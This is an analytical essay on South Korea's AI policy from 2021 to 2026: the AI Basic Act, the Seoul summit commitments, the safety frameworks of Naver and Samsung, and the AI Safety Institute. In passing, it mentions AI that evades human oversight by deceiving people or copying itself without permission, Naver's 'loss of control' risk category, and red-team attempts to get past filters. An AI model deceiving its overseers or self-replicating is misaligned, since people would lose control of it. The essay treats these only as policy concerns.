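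In May 2021, 120 civil society groups called for an AI law with a national supervisor, risk assessments, public participation and remedies for victims, according to an article by Oh Byoung-il for APC, an international network of digital rights groups. Oh heads Jinbonet, one of the Korean groups involved. Members of parliament proposed very different bills that year. Nearly three-quarters of one bill's text was about developing AI, and it only called on companies to "endeavour" to make AI trustworthy. A later bill gave developers specific duties for "high-risk AI" and gave users rights, much like the AI Act the European Commission had proposed in April.

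### The fight over "allow first, regulate later"

A 2022 bill was meant to satisfy both sides. It kept the category of high-risk AI but required companies to do little more than notify people of its use. It also adopted the principle of "allow first, regulate later" from the general law on administrative rules. On 14 February 2023 a parliamentary subcommittee approved a merged bill that contained the same principle. The clause was declaratory, meaning it stated a policy without creating specific rights or duties. Park reports that the ministry put much of its early effort into keeping the clause.

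Civil society groups held an emergency press conference against the bill in March 2023. According to Oh, their main objection was that the bill contained nothing to put the "regulate later" half of the principle into effect. It did not require companies to control the risks of their systems, set no penalties, and offered no remedy to people harmed by them.

In a 2024 joint opinion, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서*, Jinbonet, the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy argued that regulating after the fact only works if somebody notices the harm and can trace its cause. A job applicant may never find out that an AI system rejected them unfairly, and an investigator may not be able to find out either if the company had no duty to keep records. The groups also expected bans to be harder to pass once companies had built the products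 and would fight to keep them.

The National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body whose recommendations are not binding, took a similar position. In 2020 it told parliament that a law to promote the AI industry should include human rights protections, according to Park Cheol-eung's Asia Economy article *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*. In August 2023 it recommended that parliament delete the "allow first" clause and require human rights impact assessments, in which a company examines how an AI system could affect people's rights before using it.

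Supporters of light regulation thought Europe was a poor model. According to Oh, they argued that the EU was regulating AI because it was behind in developing it, while Korea had its own industry to lose. The worry was reasonable, since few countries outside the United States and China have internet companies that can compete with Google. In 2025, Naver had about 63% of the Korean search market and Google about 30%, according to figures cited by Park. But many companies disliked the merged bill too, because of its duties for high-risk AI. With opponents on both sides, the bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in May 2024, though the science minister had warned that month that the opportunity would be lost.

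Accounts differ on when the clause was removed. Park says the new parliament removed it while reviewing the bills in 2024. The civil society opinion, from October 2024, says the previous parliament had already deleted it and two new bills had brought it back. Negotiators had probably dropped it from a revised draft that never came to a vote. One of the new bills came from each main party, so the clause still had support in both, but it had become an obstacle to passing any law.

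Dropping the principle changed less than the dispute might suggest, because it remained in the general law on administrative rules, which covers all new technologies. When the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, the ministry also described it in a press release as focused on promoting industry and limited to the "minimum necessary regulation".

The Human Rights Commission's other recommendation succeeded only in part. The Act provides for impact assessments, but companies need only "endeavour" to carry them out. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, a 2026 interview, a civil society speaker complained that nobody had consulted the commission and that the law did not reflect its views at all. That overstates the case, given what happened to the "allow first" clause, but it fairly describes the impact assessments, whose details the ministry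 and its agencies worked out themselves.

### Nineteen bills

Voters elected a new parliament in April 2024, and the opposition Democratic Party kept its large majority. President Yoon Suk Yeol's People Power Party still led the government. Members soon began proposing AI bills again, and by November there were nineteen. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) counts five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both.

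The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024) describes a September 2024 hearing at which the ruling party emphasised promoting AI and the opposition emphasised safety. Kyoungjin Choi, a law professor at Gachon University, wanted the law to contain only the most fundamental principles, with separate rules for each sector. A speaker from People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy insisted on effective enforcement. Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research institute, recommended a minimal set of standards that parliament could refine later. Bae became minister of science and ICT in July 2025, which put him in charge of enforcing the Act.

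The civil society opinion reviewed the eleven bills before parliament at the end of October. Only one banned any use of AI, and it left the list of bans to a presidential decree. None set a penalty for companies that neglected their duties for high-risk AI. Under all eleven, the Ministry of Science and ICT would be in charge, but the groups wanted an independent regulator. They argued that the ministry leaned towards promoting industry and had shown little expertise or interest in safety.

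Only two of the eleven bills had duties aimed at the dangers of general-purpose or generative models. One, from the Democratic Party's Kim Woo-young, would have made developers of high-risk foundation models report their safety tests, security measures and training data. The other, from Jeong Jeom-sik of the People Power Party, included a duty to make generative AI safe and provided for a national AI safety institute. The final Act has almost the same title as Jeong's bill and also provides for a safety institute and a safety duty, though the duty applies to the largest AI systems. So the idea of a frontier safety duty did not come only from the party that wanted stricter rules.

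In November the parties agreed to pass the AI bill within the year and to repeal an unpopular law on mobile phone discounts, Asia Economy reported in *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*. On 26 November the parliamentary committee for science and broadcasting merged the nineteen bills into one and approved it unanimously, according to the law firm Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The merged bill called high-risk AI "high-impact AI", a term from a Canadian bill that never became law.

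Only three of the committee's twenty members had a background in science or IT and eleven were former journalists, Park notes, because the committee also handles broadcasting, which Korean parties fight over bitterly. Park thinks this lack of expertise let mistakes through, such as two overlapping rules on labelling AI-generated content.

The merged bill also gave the ministry power to investigate suspected violations. A ruling-party member later objected that this power was not in the original bills. The October versions had no penalties for neglecting high-risk duties either, so parliament seems to have added many of the Act's enforcement provisions in the final few weeks. The civil society groups had asked for this, but adding the provisions so late left very little time to discuss whether a ministry that promotes the industry should hold those powers.

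### Passage after martial law

On 3 December 2024, My Daily's 박성규 reported that the last two votes on the bill would likely take place on 9 and 10 December, and that companies were complaining about its vague terms. That night President Yoon declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Within hours members voted to end it, and on 14 December they impeached Yoon.

The Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks bills from other committees before the final vote, took up the AI bill on 17 December. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* recounts the debate over the bill's exemption for AI used in defence and national security. The bill left the scope of this exemption to a presidential decree. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party pointed out that someone had just tracked lawmakers' locations during what Kim called the "insurrection", and asked whether the exemption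 would allow that. Yoo Sang-im, the science minister, replied that this was a basic law and that parliament could pass separate laws on defence later.

An official from the culture ministry then asked for a rule requiring AI companies to disclose their training data. Yoo said that the acting president had settled the matter that morning, and suggested that the official had bypassed superiors. The committee's chair wanted to pass the bill at once and amend any unfinished parts later, and the committee approved it the same day.

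The full parliament passed the Act on 26 December 2024. Kyoungjin Choi describes the vote as having overwhelming bipartisan support in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The next day, parliament, which had already impeached the president, impeached the acting president.

The political crisis was probably not the main reason the Act left details unsettled. The parties had agreed on the text a week before martial law, and the original timetable would have given the judiciary committee even less time. The crisis may have distracted members and reporters who would otherwise have examined the bill more closely. But the minister's position that details could be left to later laws was normal for a framework act.

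### A framework act with binding duties

The Act has 43 articles, which Park sorts into four groups.

| Provisions | Articles | Number of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, definitions and principles | 1–5 | 5 |
| Plan, committee and institutes | 6–12, 39, 41, 42 | 10 |
| Promotion of AI | 13–26, 37, 38 | 16 |
| Regulation | 27–36, 40, 43 | 12 |

Most of the AI Basic Act follows the usual pattern of a Korean framework act, with a basic plan every three years, a committee under the president and a policy centre. The articles on promoting AI cover research funding, training data, data centres, regional clusters and help for small firms, which get priority. Four of the twelve articles on regulation deal with ethical principles and other voluntary measures.

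The next six articles, 31 to 36, include duties that are more unusual for a framework act: to tell users about AI, label AI-generated content, manage the risks of high-impact AI and make the largest systems safe. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation and can impose fines of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. But Parliament left many important details to the government. Yang Seung-yeop (2025), a researcher at the Korea Labor Institute, criticises the Act for this and sees it as a mix of the European and American approaches that leans towards promoting AI.

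### Two explanations for the Act

One explanation is the growth-first tradition that *Defining risk in AI legislation* described seven months before the Act passed. Plenty of evidence supports it. The 2019 strategy, the voluntary ethical standards, the "allow first" clause and, on balance, the Act itself all put growth first. Even Yoo's argument to parliament in December 2024 for passing the bill quickly was that the country needed it.

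Korea's growth-first planning tradition doesn't explain why the Act has binding duties. Japan, the original example of a developmental state, passed an AI law in 2025 that promotes the technology and relies on government guidance instead of penalties. If the planning tradition had been the only influence, Korea would probably have passed a similar law.

Park offers a different explanation, that officials were rent-seeking, or pursuing power for their own organisation at the public's expense. Between 2008 and 2017, successive governments combined the former science ministry with the former Ministry of Information and Communication, which regulated telecom companies. AI policy went to the telecom side. Park argues that this regulator had long been expanding its authority. It began as a postal agency, took on telecoms, and then stretched telecom law to cover internet providers and online platforms.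 An AI law that applied to every industry would give it authority that other ministries might otherwise claim.

The ministry also wanted a law quickly. Park sees some merit in this, because the Korean public and media tend to blame the government when an accident happens and there is no law to punish anyone. The quickest way to win a majority was to combine promotion and regulation in one bill, which gave industry support and gave civil society groups and progressive lawmakers the legal duties they wanted. Political scientists call such a trade logrolling. According to Park, ministry officials said informally that promotion was the main purpose and that regulation was politically unavoidable.

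There is good evidence that the ministry put speed first. Two successive ministers publicly pressed parliament to hurry, and parliament passed the Act with problems that people had already pointed out. In October 2024, for example, the civil society groups asked whether a hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients would be a business with duties or a user whom the law protects. The Act did not settle this. Park makes much the same criticism of the final text. Since the groups wanted a stricter law and Park wanted a lighter one, their agreement carries some weight.

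The evidence about motives is weaker because nobody else can check what officials said informally. Park's claim that rent-seeking is undeniable goes too far. A ministry could choose a law covering all industries simply because the EU had done so and Korean civil society groups were demanding the same.

Park was also involved in the events the article covers. When the ministry's leaders asked for expert advice on the EU proposal in 2021, Park told them not to copy it, but they chose a similar design anyway. Park later joined the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that coordinates AI policy, and chaired a group of scholars whose draft became the prototype for the committee's instruction to the ministry to amend the Act. Park therefore has a professional stake in showing that the Act was a mistake. But the same ministry funded the research, which would give most people a reason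 to soften their criticism of it. Park discloses all of this in the article.

The two explanations also overlap more than Park suggests. The Ministry of Information and Communication, which was behind the CDMA standard, had always both regulated and promoted companies, so the telecom regulator was itself part of the planning tradition. In the dispute over "allow first, regulate later", the ministry first defended a growth-first principle, as the historical explanation would predict. It then accepted a bill without the principle, which makes sense if, as Park says, the ministry cared more about passing a law than about its contents.

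### One law for promotion and regulation

The practical argument for a combined law is that it puts one ministry in charge. Before the Act, several ministries pursued their own AI policies, and The Korea Times reported that this caused difficulties for companies. Now companies know which ministry to deal with, and parliament can hold one minister responsible if the rules fail. The ministry's close ties to AI developers may also help it regulate them well, as Evans's theory suggests.

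Combining support for industry with safety duties also made the law easier to pass. Bills in 2023 that focused on companies' responsibility for AI did not advance, while no one on the science committee opposed the combined bill. Many members who mainly wanted support for industry voted for the safety duties as part of that bill, and might well have blocked them in a separate one.

There was much less agreement outside parliament. In November 2024, civil society groups asked in a public statement whom the law was for. Five days after the law passed, the research institute of Korea's internet industry association released a paper called "Promotion Laws That Block Industry", according to Asia Economy's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*.

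The government also probably did not need a new law to promote AI. The civil society opinion points out that the informatisation law already provided a legal basis, and that the ministry had budgeted about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025 before the Act existed. The promotional chapters probably mattered more for winning votes than for enabling the spending.

The most detailed case against putting AI strategy, promotion and regulation into a single law comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies and usually favours light regulation. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* says Korea was the first country to do this. It praises the national plan and central control of resources, but argues that bad rules in one part of a combined law can undermine the rest.

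Funding and restricting AI in the same law makes it harder to define AI. A broad definition keeps promising research eligible for funding, but it also subjects ordinary software to the restrictions. ITIF thinks the Act's definition of an AI system could cover even statistical models in spreadsheets. The combined design is not the only cause of this problem, since the EU's AI Act is mainly regulatory and has a similarly broad definition.

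ITIF also objects to the presidential committee's power. When the committee recommends a change to a law or system, the ministry responsible must draw up a plan to carry it out. ITIF worries that a body with broad but shallow knowledge will dictate rules for medicine, finance and transport. It would leave those rules to the ministries that know each field.

ITIF's other complaints would apply equally to a law that only regulated AI. Its newspaper column *Korea's Basic AI Act Risks Stalling the Engine It Seeks to Build* compares judging AI by training compute to judging the safety of aircraft by the size of their fuel tanks. The general point is fair, but the column wrongly describes compute as a test for high-impact AI, when the Act uses it for the separate safety duty on the largest systems.

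ITIF's alternative is less convincing for frontier AI than for other AI. A health ministry can set standards for diagnostic software, but a general-purpose model can write code, give medical advice and answer questions about chemistry, so no single sector's ministry is responsible for it. For such models, ITIF would drop the compute threshold and have the AI Safety Institute test systems after companies deploy them. These tests could catch many ordinary failures, but they would come too late to stop a company from releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons.

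## The Seoul AI summit and the company safety commitments, 2024 to 2026

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised the Korean and British governments that they would not release a model whose severe risks they could not control. Two of the companies, Naver and Samsung Electronics, were Korean. The two governments hosted the summit as a follow-up to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Korea's parliament did not pass the country's first general AI law, the AI Basic Act, until seven months later, so the summit is a good test of what the government could get from AI developers just by asking.

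### Why Korea wanted a broader agenda

The Bletchley summit dealt mainly with the dangers of frontier AI. The Seoul summit's name left out "safety", which became one of three themes. President Yoon Suk Yeol proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as the values that should govern AI, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). On the first day, national leaders discussed innovation, inclusivity and the promises made at Bletchley by video. Safety was on their ministers' agenda the next day.

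Korea stood to gain from both additions. Under "innovation", the ministers' final statement supports easier access to AI resources for start-ups and small firms. It also encourages the use of low-power AI chips, which several Korean companies were developing. "Inclusivity" is mostly about sharing the benefits of AI with poorer countries and vulnerable people, but the leaders' declaration also calls for linguistic and cultural diversity. This suits Korea, whose companies sell Korean-language models as an alternative to American ones.

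Korean officials presented safety as good for business. During the summit, Prime Minister Han Duck-soo told a forum at KIST, the state research institute, that safety was "a crucial factor determining sustainability in the global market", The Korea Times (2024) reported. The government had made much the same argument for its robot ethics charter in 2007.

Hosting the summit also gave Korea some diplomatic standing. Ramage (2024), in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, described the country as an important facilitator of international talks on AI. Yoon promised at the summit to create a Korean AI Safety Institute, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. The institute opened in November 2024.

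### Five documents

The summit produced three government texts and two company pledges, which are easy to confuse.

| Document | Who agreed to it | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals |
| Seoul Statement of Intent on AI safety science, 21 May | The leaders who signed the Declaration, as an annex to it | An international network for safety research and testing |
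| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 companies, later 20 | Risk thresholds and published safety frameworks |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Kinds of severe risk, support for innovation, wider access to AI |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge, 22 May | 14 companies, later 15 | Responsible AI, investment, training and help for small firms |

The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China signed none of the government texts, although the Chinese company Zhipu joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the start.

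Alongside the broader agenda, ministers agreed on a fairly specific text about safety, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. They said a model could be severely dangerous if it could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also recognised that governments have a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their countries.

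But they did not agree on how much risk would be too much. They planned to work on thresholds with companies and researchers, and stated an "ambition" to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The main statement from that summit set no thresholds.

The business pledge was closer to Korea's usual way of working with industry. Its original signatories included six Korean companies: Samsung Electronics, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT, Naver and Kakao. In the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, the signatories promised to keep investing in advanced models, work with start-ups, offer internships and develop services for vulnerable people. They also promised internal policies to find risks and respond to safety incidents. However, the pledge contains no risk thresholds, no deadline and no conditions under which a company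 would hold back a model.

Four of the six Korean companies signed only this softer document. They include LG and SK Telecom, which both build their own large language models.

### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments have eight numbered clauses and an introduction, in which the companies promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

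Under clause I, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company should also consider, again as appropriate, test results from outside evaluators and its home government.

Clause II covers the thresholds at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable without adequate safeguards. The company should explain how it chose them, give specific examples and monitor how close its models come to them. It should take advice from "trusted actors", who can include its home government. Clause III covers the safeguards, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy).

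Under Clause IV, a company has to set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may keep developing or releasing the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk that low, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a company decides that its models must not enable an amateur to break into a well-defended corporate network, and tests show that a new model does. The company adds filters to block such requests and asks its own testers to get around them. It can release the model only if they fail. The company judges its own compliance throughout this process.

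Under the remaining clauses, companies promised to keep improving these methods (clause V) and to give named people the responsibility and resources to carry them out (clause VI). They would disclose what they were doing unless this increased the risk or revealed commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and would share more detail with their home governments where appropriate (clause VII). They would explain what part outsiders play in checking them (clause VIII). A company can change its approach but must publicly give its reasons.

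The text assigns nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, a UK government press release from the summit's first day, Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said he expected companies to take effective safety measures and hoped they would build networks with the AI Safety Institute.

The definition of frontier AI creates another gap, especially for Korea. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, so a company some way behind the leaders could argue that the clauses apply to none of its models, although it would still have promised to publish a framework.

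### Naver's frameworks of 2024 and 2026

Naver, which runs Korea's largest search engine and develops the HyperCLOVA X language models, published its AI Safety Framework in June 2024, about eight months before the deadline. Its fuller description, NAVER (2024), covers two kinds of risk: "loss of control", in which AI causes "severe disempowerment of the human species", and "misuse", in which people use AI to do harm, such as by making biochemical weapons.

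To address the risk of losing control of AI, Naver said it would evaluate frontier models every three months, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. It suggested using the amount of computing as an indicator of performance, since larger systems usually perform better. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text (*C* ≈ 6*ND*), so a model with two and a half times as many parameters, trained on two and a half times as much text, would take about six times the compute and be due for a test.

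For misuse, Naver used a matrix that classified systems by purpose (general or special) and by need for safety guardrails (high or low).

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until Naver has taken more safety measures |
| Special purpose | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

A committee of the board makes the final decision. All this follows the outline of the Seoul commitments, but Naver left out the most important part, the thresholds for risk. It said how often it would test for loss of control but not which result would count as dangerous, and it gave no measurable test for when the need for guardrails in its matrix is "high".

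On 7 July 2026, Naver replaced the framework with *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which covers services rather than models. It sorts risks by who or what could be harmed (users, the wider public or the AI service ecosystem) and by the type of harm (to physical safety, economic interests or fair treatment). Naver applies the strictest treatment to services with a large potential effect in areas that the AI Basic Act counts as high-impact. It assesses these services before launch and keeps evaluating them afterwards.

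The new framework has no category for loss of control, no special treatment of frontier models and no fixed testing interval. It also omits the earlier rule against deploying the riskiest systems. Naver says it will determine whether a service "meets our safety standards", but doesn't say what those standards are.

Naver says it added services to the framework because its products have changed. Song Dae-seop, who leads its AI safety policy, told a forum in Seoul that the challenge had grown from making one model safe to running services that combine several models for tens of millions of people. The newspaper Edaily covered the talk in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026). The reason is sensible, because a shopping agent can spend a customer's money badly even if the model behind it would pass every test for weapons knowledge.

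It is not a reason to drop loss of control, particularly since Naver also says that its services are moving towards agents that reason and act autonomously. The Seoul commitments required Naver to explain such a change publicly. Naver may still be running the quarterly tests under an internal procedure, but it has not said so.

The company has improved its internal organisation, at least on paper. In March 2026 it set up an AI Safety Center to support and train the teams that build its services. The board's risk management committee still has the final say.

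### Samsung's framework

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is a five-page document about on-device AI, the comparatively small models that run on phones and other consumer electronics. Samsung describes how it checks its training data and tests each model with public benchmarks for toxicity, bias and truthfulness. A red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, works in an isolated environment and reports its findings to the developers. The developers might then retrain the model or choose a safer one, and the evaluators plan another assessment.

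These measures are useful for making a phone assistant less offensive or harder to hack. But Samsung doesn't name any severe risks of the kind the Seoul commitments cover, set thresholds for them or promise to stop development. It describes its evaluations as "periodical" without stating an interval. On its website, Samsung's *AI Ethics* describes a strategy committee, chaired by the chief executive, that discusses important AI issues, and a diagnostic process that also covers "dangerous information".

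Samsung could reasonably say that a model small enough for a phone is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon. If it had no frontier models, it could have said so in a framework and explained what it would do if it built one. When METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, compares these policies, it looks for capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. METR (2025) left Samsung's document out of the comparison and listed it with IBM's in a footnote on "similar documents".

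### How the frameworks compare

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories soon after the deadline and found that ten had failed to fulfil every part of the promise in public (The Midas Project, 2025). Six received an F, and Anthropic received the best grade, a B-.

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by the French non-profit SaferAI. It scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the criterion as fully as possible. One researcher first scored risk governance and another the other three areas, and two more then checked the scores for consistency. The study covers Naver's 2024 framework but leaves out Samsung.

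| Area | Naver | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Setting and measuring risk limits | 7% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 8% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 18% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 10% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Only Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lower overall than Naver, at 8%. Naver scored 90% for how clearly it said when it would test, second only to Anthropic. It also scored 90% for oversight by a board committee, level with OpenAI, though it had told the public very little about what the committee would look for. But it scored only 10% for its rules on pausing development and 0% on commitments to share its test results.

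The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since no company came close to 50% overall. Scoring also involves judgment, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The larger limitation is that the study measures what companies wrote. Naver may do more than it publishes, and a company with an excellent document may ignore it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results.

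Google DeepMind had weakened its promises before Naver did, replacing its fixed testing interval with a promise of "regular" evaluations, and the study records weakened commitments at Anthropic and OpenAI as well. Still, the quarterly timetable was one of the best parts of Naver's 2024 framework, and the 2026 version omits it.

### Did the Korean government's influence make a difference?

The Korean state can do more for its AI companies than most governments, and companies that want its help have a reason to keep their promises to it. If Amsden's account of conditional support applies to voluntary pledges, we would expect Naver and Samsung to have taken their pledges more seriously than companies that needed nothing from the Korean government.

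Naver's speed is some evidence for this. It published its framework months before Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which waited until just before the deadline. Naver's home government had hosted the summit, so being late would have been embarrassing.

The overall record is much less favourable. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework for severe risks by December 2025. These were nine of the eleven American companies, one of the two Korean companies, one of the two from the United Arab Emirates, and Canada's only signatory. France's only signatory had not published one, and neither had any of the three Chinese signatories, a finding that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reports for China. China's government has more power over its companies than Korea's does, but it had not brokered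 this promise, so the Chinese result mainly shows that such power has no effect when a government does not use it.

Two Korean companies are too few to support a conclusion from these counts alone. If Samsung had published a proper framework, both companies would have done so.

The voluntary AI commitments that companies made to the White House are a better comparison. Sixteen companies, most of them American, signed them between July 2023 and July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies' public conduct. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, all scored at least 66%. The other ten averaged 40.7%, even though they had made their promises to the same government.

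SaferAI's scores follow the same pattern. The six companies that belonged to the Forum in 2024 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) average 24%, and the other six average 14%. The Forum's guidance on writing frameworks probably helps. Its members also build the most capable models, so they have more safety staff and more critics reading what they publish. The kind of company seems to matter more than which government asked for the commitments.

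If the Korean government had pressed Naver privately, Naver's framework might show signs of that pressure, because the Seoul commitments invite home governments to help set thresholds and receive confidential information. Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 0% for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk to accept, and 10% for saying what it would share with governments and other companies. Almost every company got 0% for consultation, but Naver was one of those most likely to score higher.

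The most likely explanation is that the government had influence and did not use it. The Seoul commitments included no equivalent of the certification test for CDMA equipment. Companies wrote their own requirements, and the text did not tie government support to the results. Officials also had less freedom to press companies informally after the Constitutional Court's 2017 ruling.

Naver's 2026 framework suggests that the company paid more attention to the AI Basic Act than to its Seoul commitments. The framework cites the Act as a reason for the changes and uses its definition of high-impact AI, but does not mention the commitments. Naver's move into AI services would probably have led it to revise the framework anyway. Even so, the company's procedures now include the Act's categories but leave out much of what it promised at the summit. Naver does not discuss the Act's safety duty for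 the largest AI systems.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, France brought together governments and companies to sign another declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories named the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. But neither Korea nor any Korean company is among the initial signatories listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration remained open to new signatures.

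The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google and Meta did not sign. Of the ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration, only Canada and France signed. Even Britain, Korea's co-host in 2024, did not, so Korea's absence is not strong evidence that it had lost interest in safety.

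The Paris Call shares some of the Seoul commitments' weaknesses. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it is too weak. The official versions also differ. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas where results are urgently needed, but the Canadian text leaves it out.

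The Paris Call's commitments on standards, though, go further than what the companies promised in Seoul. Its signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent outside evaluation. A Korean company that signed would have promised to meet standards it had not written itself. Naver's 2026 framework provides only for seeking advice from independent experts.

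## The Korean AI Safety Institute, 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) that President Yoon promised at the Seoul summit opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a district of technology companies south of Seoul. It tests AI models for danger and is part of ETRI, the state laboratory that developed Korea's CDMA system. ETRI answers to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which also promotes the AI industry.

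The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, said at the opening that it would help Korean AI companies reduce the risks that hold back their competitiveness abroad, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. The same day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies formed a consortium with the institute and agreed to cooperate on safety policy, testing and research.

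### Legal status and budget

Parliament passed the AI Basic Act, the institute's legal basis, a month after the institute opened (Lee, 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). Article 12 lets the science minister run an AI safety institute to analyse risks, develop ways of testing for them and work with other countries. The article gives the institute no powers over companies.

The institute was originally meant to have a staff of about thirty. In October 2025 Kim expected a sharp increase in funding for 2026 and wanted to spend it on more testing, according to *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025). The best recent budget figures cover the whole ministry. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports figures from the draft 2027 budget obtained by Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party member of the parliamentary science committee. The ministry plans to spend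 27.4 billion won (about $18 million) on AI safety and trust, and 6.149 trillion won, 224 times as much, on models, computing and data. In 2024 the ratio was 36 to 1. The safety money also has to cover work on deepfakes, ethics and impact assessments, so the institute can expect only part of it.

The ratio makes the neglect look worse than it is. A single 3.85 trillion won purchase of GPU servers makes up more than 60% of the larger sum, and hardware costs far more than a team of testers. Without that purchase, the ratio would be about 84 to 1. Safety spending is also due to rise by 36%. But good tests need computing power too. Kim said in November 2026 that testing is getting more expensive because testers have to repeat long runs many times to test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

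### What the institute can and cannot do

AISI cannot make a developer hand over a model. In a November 2026 interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, Kim Myung-joo called access to models the main unsolved problem. Kim said companies do not give the institute access just because it wants to evaluate a model, and that it would have to gain access through diplomacy and new rules.

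Three months earlier the ministry had confirmed that AISI had never evaluated a model before its release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) added that Korea had no legal or institutional channel for the state to receive an unreleased model. Yet in the November interview Kim listed "prior" evaluations for Kakao and the National Assembly among the institute's achievements. His statement is consistent with the ministry's if those evaluations checked how the organisations planned to use AI, rather than an unreleased model.

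The institute also cannot block a release. Kim said it neither licenses models nor halts them. It supplies evidence, and the company and the government decide whether to launch the model or restrict a dangerous function. Under the AI Basic Act, the ministry has the power to issue a corrective order.

It is less clear whether AISI can publish a failing result. Kim said in June 2026 that AISI would publish as much as possible unless the company concerned refused, and that it might hide a model's name if the company asked, according to ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026). This rule is weak because the company with the worst result has the most reason to refuse.

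The institute also doesn't need a developer's cooperation to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download one. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did this with a Chinese model released on 16 June 2026. About three weeks later it published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report that names the model, compares its hacking ability with that of a named American model and describes its safeguards as mixed. An American agency has little reason to be tactful about a Chinese company. AISI could test a Korean open-weight model the same way, but it would find it harder to publish such a frank report about a Korean company.

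### Forty-two models, few published results

Between January 2025 and April 2026, AISI evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models. In May 2026 it published the models' names and the subjects of the tests, but no scores.

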